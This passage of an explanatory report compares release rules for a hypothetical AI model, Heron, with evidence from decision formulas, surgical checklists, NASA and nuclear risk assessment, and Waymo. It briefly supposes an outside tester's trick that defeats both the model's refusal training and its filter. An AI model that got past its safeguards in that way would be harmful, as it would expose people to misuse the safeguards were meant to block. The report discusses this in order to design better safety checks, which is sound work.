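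- One group had to choose between using the formula unchanged and using only their own predictions, and 32% chose the formula.
- A second group could move each of the formula's predictions by up to 10 points if they chose to use it, and 76% did.
- A third group could replace up to 10 of its 20 predictions with their own, and 73% used it.
- The last group saw all the formula's predictions and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

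People in the second group moved the predictions by less than 5 points on average, about half what the rules allowed. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people used the formula. Letting people adjust the formula also addressed the problem that the 2015 experiments identified, because those who could adjust it were more satisfied, kept more of their confidence in it after it made mistakes, and were more willing to use it again.

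Accuracy improved as well as acceptance. All three groups that could change the formula's answers predicted better than the group that could not. The benefit came from getting more people to use the formula, and it isn't evidence that their changes improved it. Other research that Dietvorst and colleagues cite found that people's adjustments often make forecasts worse.

Suppose a formula misses by 18 points, a version that people have adjusted misses by 19, and people alone miss by 24. If 32% of people use the unadjusted formula and the rest use their own judgement, the average miss is 0.32 × 18 + 0.68 × 24, or about 22. If 76% use the adjusted version, the average is 0.76 × 19 + 0.24 × 24, or about 20. Requiring everyone to use the unadjusted formula would reduce it to 18. Allowing adjustments is therefore a sensible compromise when people are free to ignore a formula, but it is less accurate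 than requiring them to follow the formula when an organisation could do so.

A small adjustment also matters more in a release decision than in a forecast. In the mathematics task, a 3-point change would have made a prediction slightly better or worse. If Heron's specialists could adjust the test score by 3 points, they could lower it from 62% to 59%, under the 60% limit, and reverse the decision. Specialists would be under the most pressure to do this when a model had narrowly failed.

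The company could let specialists raise Heron's risk score but not lower it. They would keep some control and could still act on the outside tester's trick, but they would have no reason to adjust the score to meet a launch date. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to let qualitative concerns block a launch has a similar effect. Nobody appears to have tested whether people accept a formula as readily when they can adjust it in only one direction, and executives might object to a rule that could only become stricter.

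### Letting people design the rule

Another way to give people control is to let them design the rule before they use it. Marvin Neumann, Rob Meijer and others at the University of Groningen have studied such compromises in hiring. A master's thesis supervised by Neumann and Meijer, Budzynski's *Autonomy-Enhanced-Judgement is a Promising Decision-Tool to Improve Hiring Decisions* (2022), suggests that managers resist decision rules because the rules restrict their autonomy and because of how they believe others will see them for using one. Designing the rule could help with both, since a manager who chose the weights could take some credit for the results.

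Dawes's results suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly. A team that chose somewhat poor weights would keep much of the benefit of a formula, as long as it used the same weights every time.

An AI company's specialists would have to design the rule before they saw the new model's results. They could base it on the company's previous five models, check which of those it would have held back, and commit to using it for the next one. This could also reveal early on whether the rule produced absurd results. But the specialists would still be choosing the rule's limit as well as its weights, and a limit that is too lax will consistently approve models that should be held back.

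### Rating the parts before the whole

A less restrictive remedy leaves the final decision to judgement but controls how people reach it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described an early version in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In the 1950s, as an officer in the Israeli army, he had to improve its interviews for assessing recruits. The interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, and these impressions predicted very little.

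Kahneman had read Meehl's book, so he told the interviewers to rate six traits, such as sociability and sense of responsibility, separately. They were to ask factual questions about one trait and record a score before moving on to the next. The army would then combine the scores. The interviewers complained that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he asked them to close their eyes after the six ratings, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give an overall score.

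The sum of the six ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. To Kahneman's surprise, the overall score that interviewers gave intuitively, with their eyes closed, did about as well as the sum. Their intuition had become useful once they had to collect and rate the evidence first, so letting them use it made the procedure more acceptable without making it less accurate. This was only one case, and intuition might have worked no better than before for interviewers who had received no instructions about the six traits.

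In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted the idea for major company decisions, such as whether to buy another firm. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of factors that should determine the choice. Different people assess each factor from the evidence, as independently as possible, and the group doesn't discuss the overall decision until it has all the assessments. Its members then make a holistic judgement with the ratings in front of them. The method draws on research into structured interviews, and that research is much stronger than the evidence that the method improves one-off company decisions.

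Heron's developer could use this method without agreeing on a formula. Before testing, it would list the relevant factors, such as how well the model answers questions about pathogens, how much it helps novices, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how reliable the tests are. A different specialist would rate each factor and explain the rating in writing. The specialist assessing the safeguards would record the outside tester's trick as a serious weakness before anyone mentioned Thursday's launch.

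The panel could still approve the model, because the method sets no threshold at which a poor rating stops a release. But the minutes would show the poor rating for safeguards next to the decision, and the board could ask why the panel had discounted it. If the company wanted more protection, it could decide in advance that the lowest possible rating on any factor would block the release, and leave the panel to judge every other combination.

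## Surgical and intensive-care checklists: resistance, adoption and results

Most participants in the experiments on formulas had little at stake, but medicine offers evidence about senior professionals whose mistakes can kill. Since the early 2000s, hospitals have asked doctors to go through a checklist before they insert a tube into a vein or operate, and researchers have counted the infections and deaths that followed.

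### Michigan's intensive-care units

A central venous catheter is a tube that ends in or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along it, and in American intensive-care units this may cause 80,000 infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year, according to *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006). The researchers recruited 108 units, nearly all in Michigan, for a programme based on five known precautions. Doctors were to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

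The researchers measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate among units fell from 2.7 before the programme to zero in the first three months after its introduction. After 16 to 18 months, the infection rate was 66% lower than before the programme, allowing for differences between hospitals.

The programme included much more than the checklist, which press reports credited for the results. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead it, and they received coaching and joined a conference call every two weeks. Staff put the supplies on one cart. If a doctor skipped a precaution, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. The teams heard every month how many infections their patients had caught. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had been including chlorhexidine, a disinfectant, in their catheter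 kits, so many doctors would have had to leave the room to find some before they could follow the checklist. The researchers wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 43 hospitals had it on their carts.

The study had no control group, and all the units had volunteered. Pronovost and colleagues didn't observe whether doctors took the precautions, and they couldn't tell which part of the programme mattered most. Later research makes the overall effect more believable. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of a similar English programme, cites a randomised trial outside Michigan in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. But that trial tested the whole programme, so a hospital that copied only the checklist could not expect the same result.

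### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the planned operation, check that they have given any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the sponges afterwards. They also introduce themselves by name and role, and discuss what might go wrong.

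In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities ranging from Seattle and London to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The fall in deaths, the most famous result in this field, is a difference of about two dozen, from roughly 56 before the checklist to 32 after.

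It is unclear how the checklist achieved this. Part of the answer may be that more patients got antibiotics at the right time (83%, up from 56%). Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% while that share stayed at 94%, so the six steps can't explain the improvement there. The team discussions might, but so might the *Hawthorne effect*, the tendency of people to work better when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff could know about the study without seeing an observer.

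Some governments acted before these questions were settled. The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national programmes when the results came out in January 2009, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Pronovost had more reason than most to believe in checklists, but he was sceptical of such a large effect. One of his reasons, according to a press report quoted in Respectful Insolence's *Surgical checklists as a strategy to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009), was that the study had involved people who had "bought in".

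### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each of 101 hospitals adopted its checklist with three months afterwards. More than a third of these hospitals began using one in the same month, April 2010.

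| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was small enough to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the result doesn't prove the checklist was useless. If the observed difference of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But Ontario clearly did not halve its surgical deaths. Urbach and colleagues subtitled a later report on the study "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", and that question has been in dispute since.

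### Recorded compliance and real use

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and never less than 98% after that. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed the checklist, and the ministry then published the hospital's figure. Recording a failure would have made the coordinator's own hospital look worse in public. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted such figures, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* takes its title from his doubts.

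Evidence from elsewhere suggests he was right to doubt them. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, where teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Even when a form is complete, the team may have done the checks poorly, and there is no record of whether the surgeon was listening. Observers in a representative sample of English operating theatres found that practice varied widely between hospitals, and that teams did the checks better when the surgeon led them and everyone was present and paused.

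Poor use could explain much of the difference between the original study's results and Ontario's. The original study implies that the checklist prevents about 47% of deaths. If that is true but teams use it properly in only 39% of operations, deaths would fall by 0.39 × 47%, or about 18%, which is just within Ontario's confidence interval. A checklist that prevents only 18% of deaths, but that every team uses properly, would produce the same fall, so death rates alone can't show whether the checklist is weak or poorly used.

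Comparing patients by whether their teams completed the checklist is also unreliable. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist among patients whose teams fully completed it, and 57% higher among those whose teams did not complete it at all. The missing checklist can't have caused that rise, because nobody had used one in the earlier period. Teams probably skipped it more often in the most dangerous cases, such as emergencies, which would make completed checklists look more effective than they were.

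A regulator who wants to know whether people carry out a check therefore has to watch them do it or measure something they don't report themselves. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes WHOBARS, a scale developed for this purpose that rates how staff behave during the checks. In Michigan, the infection counts came from infection-control staff who were independent of the people carrying out the programme.

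### Too short a study or too large a claim

Some of a checklist's benefits may also take more than a few months to appear. In Michigan, infections were 38% below their starting level in the first three months after the programme began, and the reduction grew to 66% over the next year or so. In Scotland, which introduced the surgical checklist as part of a national safety programme, surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to the review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths among patients who didn't have surgery showed no similar trend.

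While Scottish hospitals were introducing the checklist, their surgical death rate fell by about 0.069 percentage points a year. The midpoints of Ontario's two study periods were nine months apart, so at the Scottish pace its death rate would have fallen by about 0.05 points. It fell by 0.06. The two sets of patients differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a worthwhile improvement could go undetected in a study of this length. However, Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they used longer and shorter periods.

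There are also good reasons to think the original study overstated the effect. Each of its eight hospitals had a local investigator to lead the project and the support of its administration, which a hospital responding to a government deadline may lack. In the four hospitals in rich countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. Urbach and colleagues point out that the other studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, includes a study of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries.

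The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, though by less than the 2009 figures suggest. Ontario's results are stronger evidence about the reporting mandate than about the checklist itself. When hospitals there had to report their use of the checklist, they reported nearly perfect compliance, but there was no clear benefit to patients, at least in the first months.

### Why doctors resisted

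*Reality check for checklists*, a commentary by Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2009), argues that the Michigan programme succeeded by changing how people worked together. Pronovost, who led the programme, co-wrote the commentary, so he was himself warning against the popular account of it. The lead author, the sociologist Charles Bosk, said the interesting question was how to win over people with "a long history of resisting checklists". According to Nichols's account of the commentary, also titled *Reality Check for Checklists*, medical training teaches doctors to be analytical and decisive, and many of them believe that a checklist undermines their expertise and gets in the way of quick decisions.

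Interviews with operating-theatre staff in England, reported by Russ and colleagues in *A qualitative evaluation of the barriers and facilitators toward implementation* (2015), support this. The most common barrier staff described to introducing the surgical checklist was resistance from senior clinicians. A nurse can read out the items, but if the consultant surgeon carries on preparing, the nurse must either challenge the surgeon or tick the box anyway. The Michigan programme explicitly allowed colleagues to stop a doctor who skipped a step. Some of the practitioners who helped design the AI fairness checklist wanted similar protection for people who object to a launch.

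Staff also complained about the checklist's design and how it fitted into their existing routines. Their complaint that it duplicated work was sometimes justified. At three of the eight hospitals in the original study, staff were already confirming the patient's identity and the operation aloud in about 99% of cases or more, so this item repeated an existing check and could prevent very few mistakes. Other items don't suit every case. A team that has worked together all morning gains little from repeating introductions before the fourth patient, and people who have to say something pointless may stop paying attention to the next item, which could matter.

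Supporters of checklists often cite aviation, but *The Problem with Checklists* (Catchpole and Russ, 2015) describes important differences between aviation and surgical checklists. All 13 normal and emergency checklists for an Airbus A319 fit on one folded card. They average seven tasks, each described in no more than three words, and a pilot can usually confirm a task immediately with a single word. The card has no boxes to tick and nowhere to sign. The surgical checklist requires several people to stop what they are doing, and some of its items, such as discussing the critical steps of the operation, have no one-word answer. Bosk and his colleagues thought baggage handling was a better comparison than take-off, because bags, like patients, come in all shapes, change hands many times and often arrive in poor condition.

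These objections are mostly about how a hospital uses a checklist, and few are reasons not to have one. Bosk judged a checklist by whether it makes people talk to each other about their work or makes the work mechanical, and he thought it could do either. He and his co-authors feared that a badly used checklist could do harm, because an organisation that thinks it has solved a problem becomes complacent.

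### Where the checklist took hold

*Effective Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation* (Conley and colleagues, 2011) reports interviews at five American hospitals that had introduced the surgical checklist. Staff adopted it where leaders explained why they should use it and showed them how. Where leaders did neither, staff became frustrated, lost interest, and eventually stopped using the checklist even though the hospital required it. Russ and colleagues recommend much the same, with particular emphasis on leadership by senior doctors. They also advise hospitals to adapt the checklist to local practice, train staff, and show them data from their own operating theatres.

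The Michigan programme had most of these features. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each team included a senior manager as well as the doctor and nurse. Units could choose the order in which they introduced the parts and change the format of the tools, but they could not drop the precautions. This resembles the experiments in which people accepted a formula more readily once they could adjust it, except that the Michigan teams adjusted only the order and format.

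The evidence for each recommended step on its own is weaker. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, nine had customised it, and the effect did not vary much with the type of checklist. Nearly all the hospitals in the study had also run some kind of educational programme or special intervention, although the province did not require formal team training. Urbach and colleagues found that early adopters, who were presumably more enthusiastic, did not have better results than late ones. These results don't refute the interview studies, because a label such as "education" can cover anything from months of coaching to an email, but they suggest that a hospital can claim to have taken the recommended steps without getting the benefit.

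South Carolina tried a more demanding approach, a voluntary twelve-part programme open to every hospital in the state that performed surgery. Each participating hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues describe the programme in the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative*, a separate 2017 paper, reports that deaths after surgery fell in the hospitals that completed the programme but not in the rest of the state.

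The comparison group makes this better evidence than a before-and-after study, because a general improvement in surgery across the state should have shown up in both groups. But the comparison doesn't remove the effect of volunteering, since a hospital whose executives and surgeons can finish a twelve-part programme together is probably well run in other ways and might have improved without a checklist. Together with the Ontario result, this fits the view that commitment matters more than the checklist, though no study has assigned commitment at random.

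### A list of known steps and a limit on an unknown risk

The surgeon and the patient decide, mostly by judgement, whether an operation is worth its risks before the team uses the surgical checklist. The checklist's 19 items help the team carry out the operation safely, and none of them covers that decision. A release criterion for an AI model is meant to settle whether the model should be released, so the hospital studies are poor evidence about whether Heron's developer should refuse to release it at 62%.

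The checklist items also have much stronger evidence behind them than Heron's limit does. Researchers already knew that clean hands and chlorhexidine prevent infections, so a doctor who objected to those items was objecting to being checked. Nobody knows whether a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60% on a written test. A specialist who objects to that number may have the better argument, and her employer shouldn't assume that she, like those doctors, is only objecting to being checked.

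Failing a checklist item also has milder consequences than failing a release criterion. If a nurse notices that the patient hasn't had antibiotics, someone gives them and the operation continues, whereas if Heron exceeds its limit, the company may have to delay it for months. Doctors resisted checks that took a minute or two and usually stopped nothing, so resistance to a limit that can stop a product is likely to be stronger, even if the limit is a good one.

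The hospital evidence applies more directly to the steps that surround a release decision. A company knows how to check whether test answers have leaked, give outside testers enough time to attack the safeguards, and collect its specialists' estimates before they discuss them. It could put these steps on a short list and let a junior employee stop the release meeting until they are done. The Ontario results suggest that the company should not rely on the launch team's report that it completed the list. An auditor could confirm when the estimates were recorded or ask the outside testers how many days they had.

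Hospitals could also tell whether their checks were working by counting infections every month. Heron's developer could count jailbreaks in the same way, but not biological attacks, so it might complete every step on its list for years without learning whether 60% was the right limit.

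## Spaceflight, nuclear power and driverless cars: how engineers came to use numerical risk criteria

Engineers who build spacecraft and nuclear reactors have to limit the risk of accidents that may never have happened, and for decades many of them distrusted attempts to estimate that risk numerically. NASA and American nuclear regulators now use such estimates routinely. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses numerical targets when deciding whether to release new software. In all three cases, people still weigh the numbers against other evidence before they decide.

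### NASA's two estimates

According to an often-repeated story, General Electric calculated in the 1960s the chance that Apollo would land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home, and NASA shelved the work and gave up on probability because the answer was alarmingly low. The story is poorly documented and its details vary. Some versions put the chance of success below 5%. An anonymous post in the online discussion *Apollo 11's chance of failure* cites a 1996 conference paper and gives a one in four chance of failure. The post adds that people thought the figures too pessimistic because they left out how much more reliable the equipment would become with experience, which would have been a reasonable objection.

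NASA's official history of the lunar spacecraft, *Chariots for Apollo*, describes friction between General Electric and NASA's centres. One participant recalled that the centres "considered us Headquarters spies". They might therefore have disliked any estimate from General Electric, but the friction isn't evidence that anyone suppressed one.

The evidence about the Space Shuttle is much better. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

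Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it couldn't show whether the engineers or the managers were right, because by the rule of three they ruled out only a loss rate above about 1 in 8. The accident was much stronger evidence, because the chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 25 flights was about 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵) if the engineers were right and about 1 in 4,000 if the managers were. When NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011, two had been lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

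The managers' estimate was also a number, and that did not protect them from wishful thinking. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* reported Feynman's charge that the agency had exaggerated safety "to the point of fantasy". He also found that NASA had gradually loosened its criteria for certifying a Shuttle as ready to fly. When a Shuttle came back safely with a known fault, people took this as a reason to fly with the fault again. Heron's developer could make the same mistake if it released a model that scored 62%, saw no harm, and concluded that 65% must be safe too.

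After Challenger, NASA began to make more use of *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks possible accidents into steps, estimates the probability of each step, and combines the estimates. Nuclear engineers had produced the first full assessment of this kind a decade earlier. They had borrowed some of their tools from aerospace, so spaceflight engineers had never rejected probability altogether.

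### How an event tree works

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in any year. A main pump should replace the lost water, and a backup should start if the main pump fails. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed.

| Main pump | Backup pump | Result | Chance per year |
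|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core stays cool | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 |
| Fails | Works | Core stays cool | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 |

The chance of core damage from a leak is therefore one in a million per year. In a full assessment, engineers repeat this calculation for many other faults and add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage. They call the total the *core damage frequency*. To estimate how often a pump fails, they use operating records or a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it.

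Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one allows for what happened at earlier branches. Suppose 1 in 10 failures of the main pump comes from a power cut that also stops the backup. Once the main pump has failed, the backup fails about 11% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), so core damage is about 11 times as likely as it would be if the pumps failed independently. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a *common-cause failure*.

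The same problem could easily be overlooked in Heron. If the outside tester's trick defeats both its refusal training and a separate filter, the second safeguard adds little protection against anyone who knows the trick. Someone who simply multiplied the two failure rates would miss this. If each safeguard stops 99% of forbidden questions, they would calculate that only 1 in 10,000 will get past both.

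### Early estimates of reactor risk

Nuclear experts had wanted a figure for the risk of a reactor disaster since at least 1950, but they lacked the operating experience and computing power to produce one. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the official historian of America's nuclear regulator, describes several failed attempts. In 1957 a study for Congress estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure.

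Congress asked for an update in 1964. One contractor used the limited operating records to estimate that there would be at most one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation. In a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that could mean two accidents a year. Another estimate, which mixed failure data with judgement, gave probabilities of one in 100 million or lower. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC's staff considered them useless, and the agency didn't publish the results.

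The AEC continued to rely on expert judgement and on *defence in depth*, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection so that its safety doesn't depend on any one of them. Its staff also had good reason to distrust figures from manufacturers. During a dispute about whether reactors might fail to shut down in an emergency, General Electric put the odds of such a failure at about 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, said the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in three countries gave estimates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

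Because of this dispute, the staff set themselves an informal goal of one in a million for a major accident and one in ten million for any single type of accident. Nobody could check whether a reactor met these goals, because by the rule of three, confirming the smaller figure would take 30 million years of reactor operation without an accident.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC tried again in 1972, largely because outsiders had stopped trusting it, which fits Porter's thesis about quantification. Opponents of nuclear power kept quoting the 1957 death toll, and a senator had demanded the unpublished update. A federal court had ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted the AEC to justify its claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to analyse. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute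 of Technology, to lead a study that employed nearly 60 experts.

People inside the AEC hesitated for different reasons. Hanauer was concerned about the method, and wondered whether they should "dare undertake such a study till we really know how". James Ramey, a commissioner, was more worried about what the study would find. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. Ramey agreed to the full study in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had barely begun the fault-tree work, gave a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects.

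The study's draft of August 1974 put the overall probability of an accident at 1 in 17,000, nearly 60 times the figure that experts had long assumed, although the predicted consequences were limited. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, whereas regulators had concentrated on a short list of major accidents that plants had to withstand. The study was therefore valuable even to people who doubted its overall estimate, because it showed which kinds of failure needed more attention.

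The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the final version in 1975. The executive summary compared the risk from reactors with more familiar dangers. The accompanying press release claimed that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Critics objected that the study compared well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, with very uncertain ones.

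### The partial withdrawal and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the study's method as the best available but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. It blamed a lack of data, questionable statistics, and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures. It couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the probabilities were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

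On 18 January 1979, the NRC (1979) withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Its staff could use the study's estimates to compare designs or rank possible accidents, as long as they took the criticisms into account, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. To estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail, they needed adequate data and a way to allow for uncertainty.

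An AI company could adopt the same distinction. Suppose Heron's developer estimates the chance of serious misuse at 1 in 1,000 with one set of safeguards and 1 in 5,000 with another. If both estimates are ten times too low for the same reason, the second set is still better. The company could act on the comparison before it trusted either figure enough to set a release limit. But the comparison could be wrong if the errors affected one estimate more than the other.

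The statement discouraged the NRC's staff despite these permissions. Wellock's shorter account, the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, quotes a senior official who recalled the statement's "chilling effect". Four days after the statement, Commissioner Gilinsky asked in *Commission Statement on the Reactor Safety Study* (1979) for a brief public explanation of the agency's basis for licensing reactors. He expected the explanation to rely heavily on the safety record so far and on the agency's reviews of design and construction.

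On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after design problems and human errors. The 1975 study had identified this type of accident as a major part of the risk. Two official inquiries urged further work on the method, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). A presidential commission under John Kemeny recommended more detailed studies of accident probabilities and consequences. The NRC's own inquiry, led by Mitchell Rogovin, found that the agency had been slow to adopt improved techniques.

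The accident supported the study's list of dangers more than its exact total. If American reactors had run for a combined 500 years by then, a rate of 1 in 17,000 per year would give about a 3% chance of at least one such accident, while a rate of 1 in a million would give 0.05%. The accident was therefore strong evidence against the old assumption, but the true rate could still have been several times higher than the study's estimate.

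### Risk-informed regulation

Kemeny's commission also led the NRC to define how safe a reactor should be, as Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explains. The NRC issued a policy in 1986 with two numerical objectives:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
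- For the population near a plant, the risk of a fatal cancer caused by its operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Suppose someone near a plant has a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in some other accident. The first objective would allow the plant to add a risk of up to 1 in 2 million. According to *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (Chilk, 1990), the commissioners wanted to define a level of risk that was "safe enough" and to increase public confidence. But they did not make the objectives a regulation. The policy mainly influenced guidelines for other decisions, such as whether the benefits of improving an existing plant justified the cost.

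Estimates were still too imprecise for anything stricter. In 1984 the NRC found that core-melt estimates were uncertain by about a factor of 10 for faults inside a plant, and by a factor of 10 to 30 for fires, earthquakes and floods. The assessments still revealed weaknesses that some plants could fix with cheap changes to procedures or minor changes to equipment. In 1988 the agency asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses and strongly encouraged them to use risk assessment. Two years later it published updated studies of five plants, which estimated the chance of a core melt at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per plant per year.

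In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as far as the methods and data allowed. It required the assessments to complement its traditional approach and support defence in depth. Under the traditional approach, regulators choose a set of accidents that a plant must withstand. The operator then uses cautious assumptions to show that values such as fuel temperature and radiation dose would stay within limits. The NRC now calls its combination of "quantitative probabilities and qualitative engineering judgment" *risk-informed* regulation.

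Suppose an operator wants to test its backup pump every six months instead of every three, and calculates from its event trees that this would raise the core damage frequency from 20 in a million per year to 21. If the only rule were a numerical limit of 100 in a million, the regulator would have to approve the change. A regulator taking a risk-informed approach also considers whether the plant would rely too heavily on its main pump, how much safety margin would remain, and how good the data are. It might keep a layer of protection that barely reduces the calculated risk, in case the analysts have missed a common cause of failure. The NRC's later guidance on changes to a plant's licence, Regulatory Guide 1.174, takes this approach.

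The NRC continued to add numerical criteria. In January 1999 it proposed thresholds and indicators for judging a plant's overall safety, according to *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, an account by Congress's auditors.

Some critics thought the NRC trusted the numbers too much. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued in 2000 that risk assessments produced overly optimistic results because they considered only damage to the core and ignored used fuel stored elsewhere on the site. It also complained that the NRC required owners to do the calculations without setting minimum standards for them. The agency's advisory committee responded in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"* that ignoring the method's benefits would be a disservice to the country. But it accepted that the group had been forced to work from summaries.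 Outsiders need the full assessments to check the assumptions behind the final number, and the committee wanted the NRC to make them easier for the public to obtain.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo must make a release decision before it puts new driving software on the road, starts driverless operation, or expands significantly into new conditions. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on how to make such decisions. The company's software is an AI system with a specific job that people have done for more than a century.

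Waymo already combined numbers with judgement in 2020. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020), the company set performance criteria in advance, mostly as rates of particular events, and gave the most attention to severe ones. It then assessed the software against each criterion and used judgement to reach an overall conclusion.

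Waymo's cars had driven too few miles for crash counts to be enough. By then they had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*), but only 74,000 of those miles were driverless. The death rate on American roads is a little over one per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even 20 million driverless miles without a death would rule out only rates above about one per 7 million miles. Waymo therefore relied heavily on simulation. In one method, it replayed recorded journeys with the new software in control. In another, the software drove with a person supervising, and engineers simulated what would have happened if that person had not taken over.

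The results still needed a benchmark. Waymo based its on a normal, safe driver. It rejected an ordinary driving test, which covers only basic skills, and considered drunk or distracted drivers too easy a comparison. United Nations and European Union rules also use human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Building such a benchmark takes judgement, because sources record crash severity differently and few break down their data by the conditions in which the cars will operate.

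Waymo described a more formal version of the process in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which lists twelve criteria, six of which appear below.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | How it judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Comparison with a human benchmark |
| Collision avoidance | Simulated emergencies that other road users cause | Minimum scores for each group of scenarios |
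| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slowing | Target rates |
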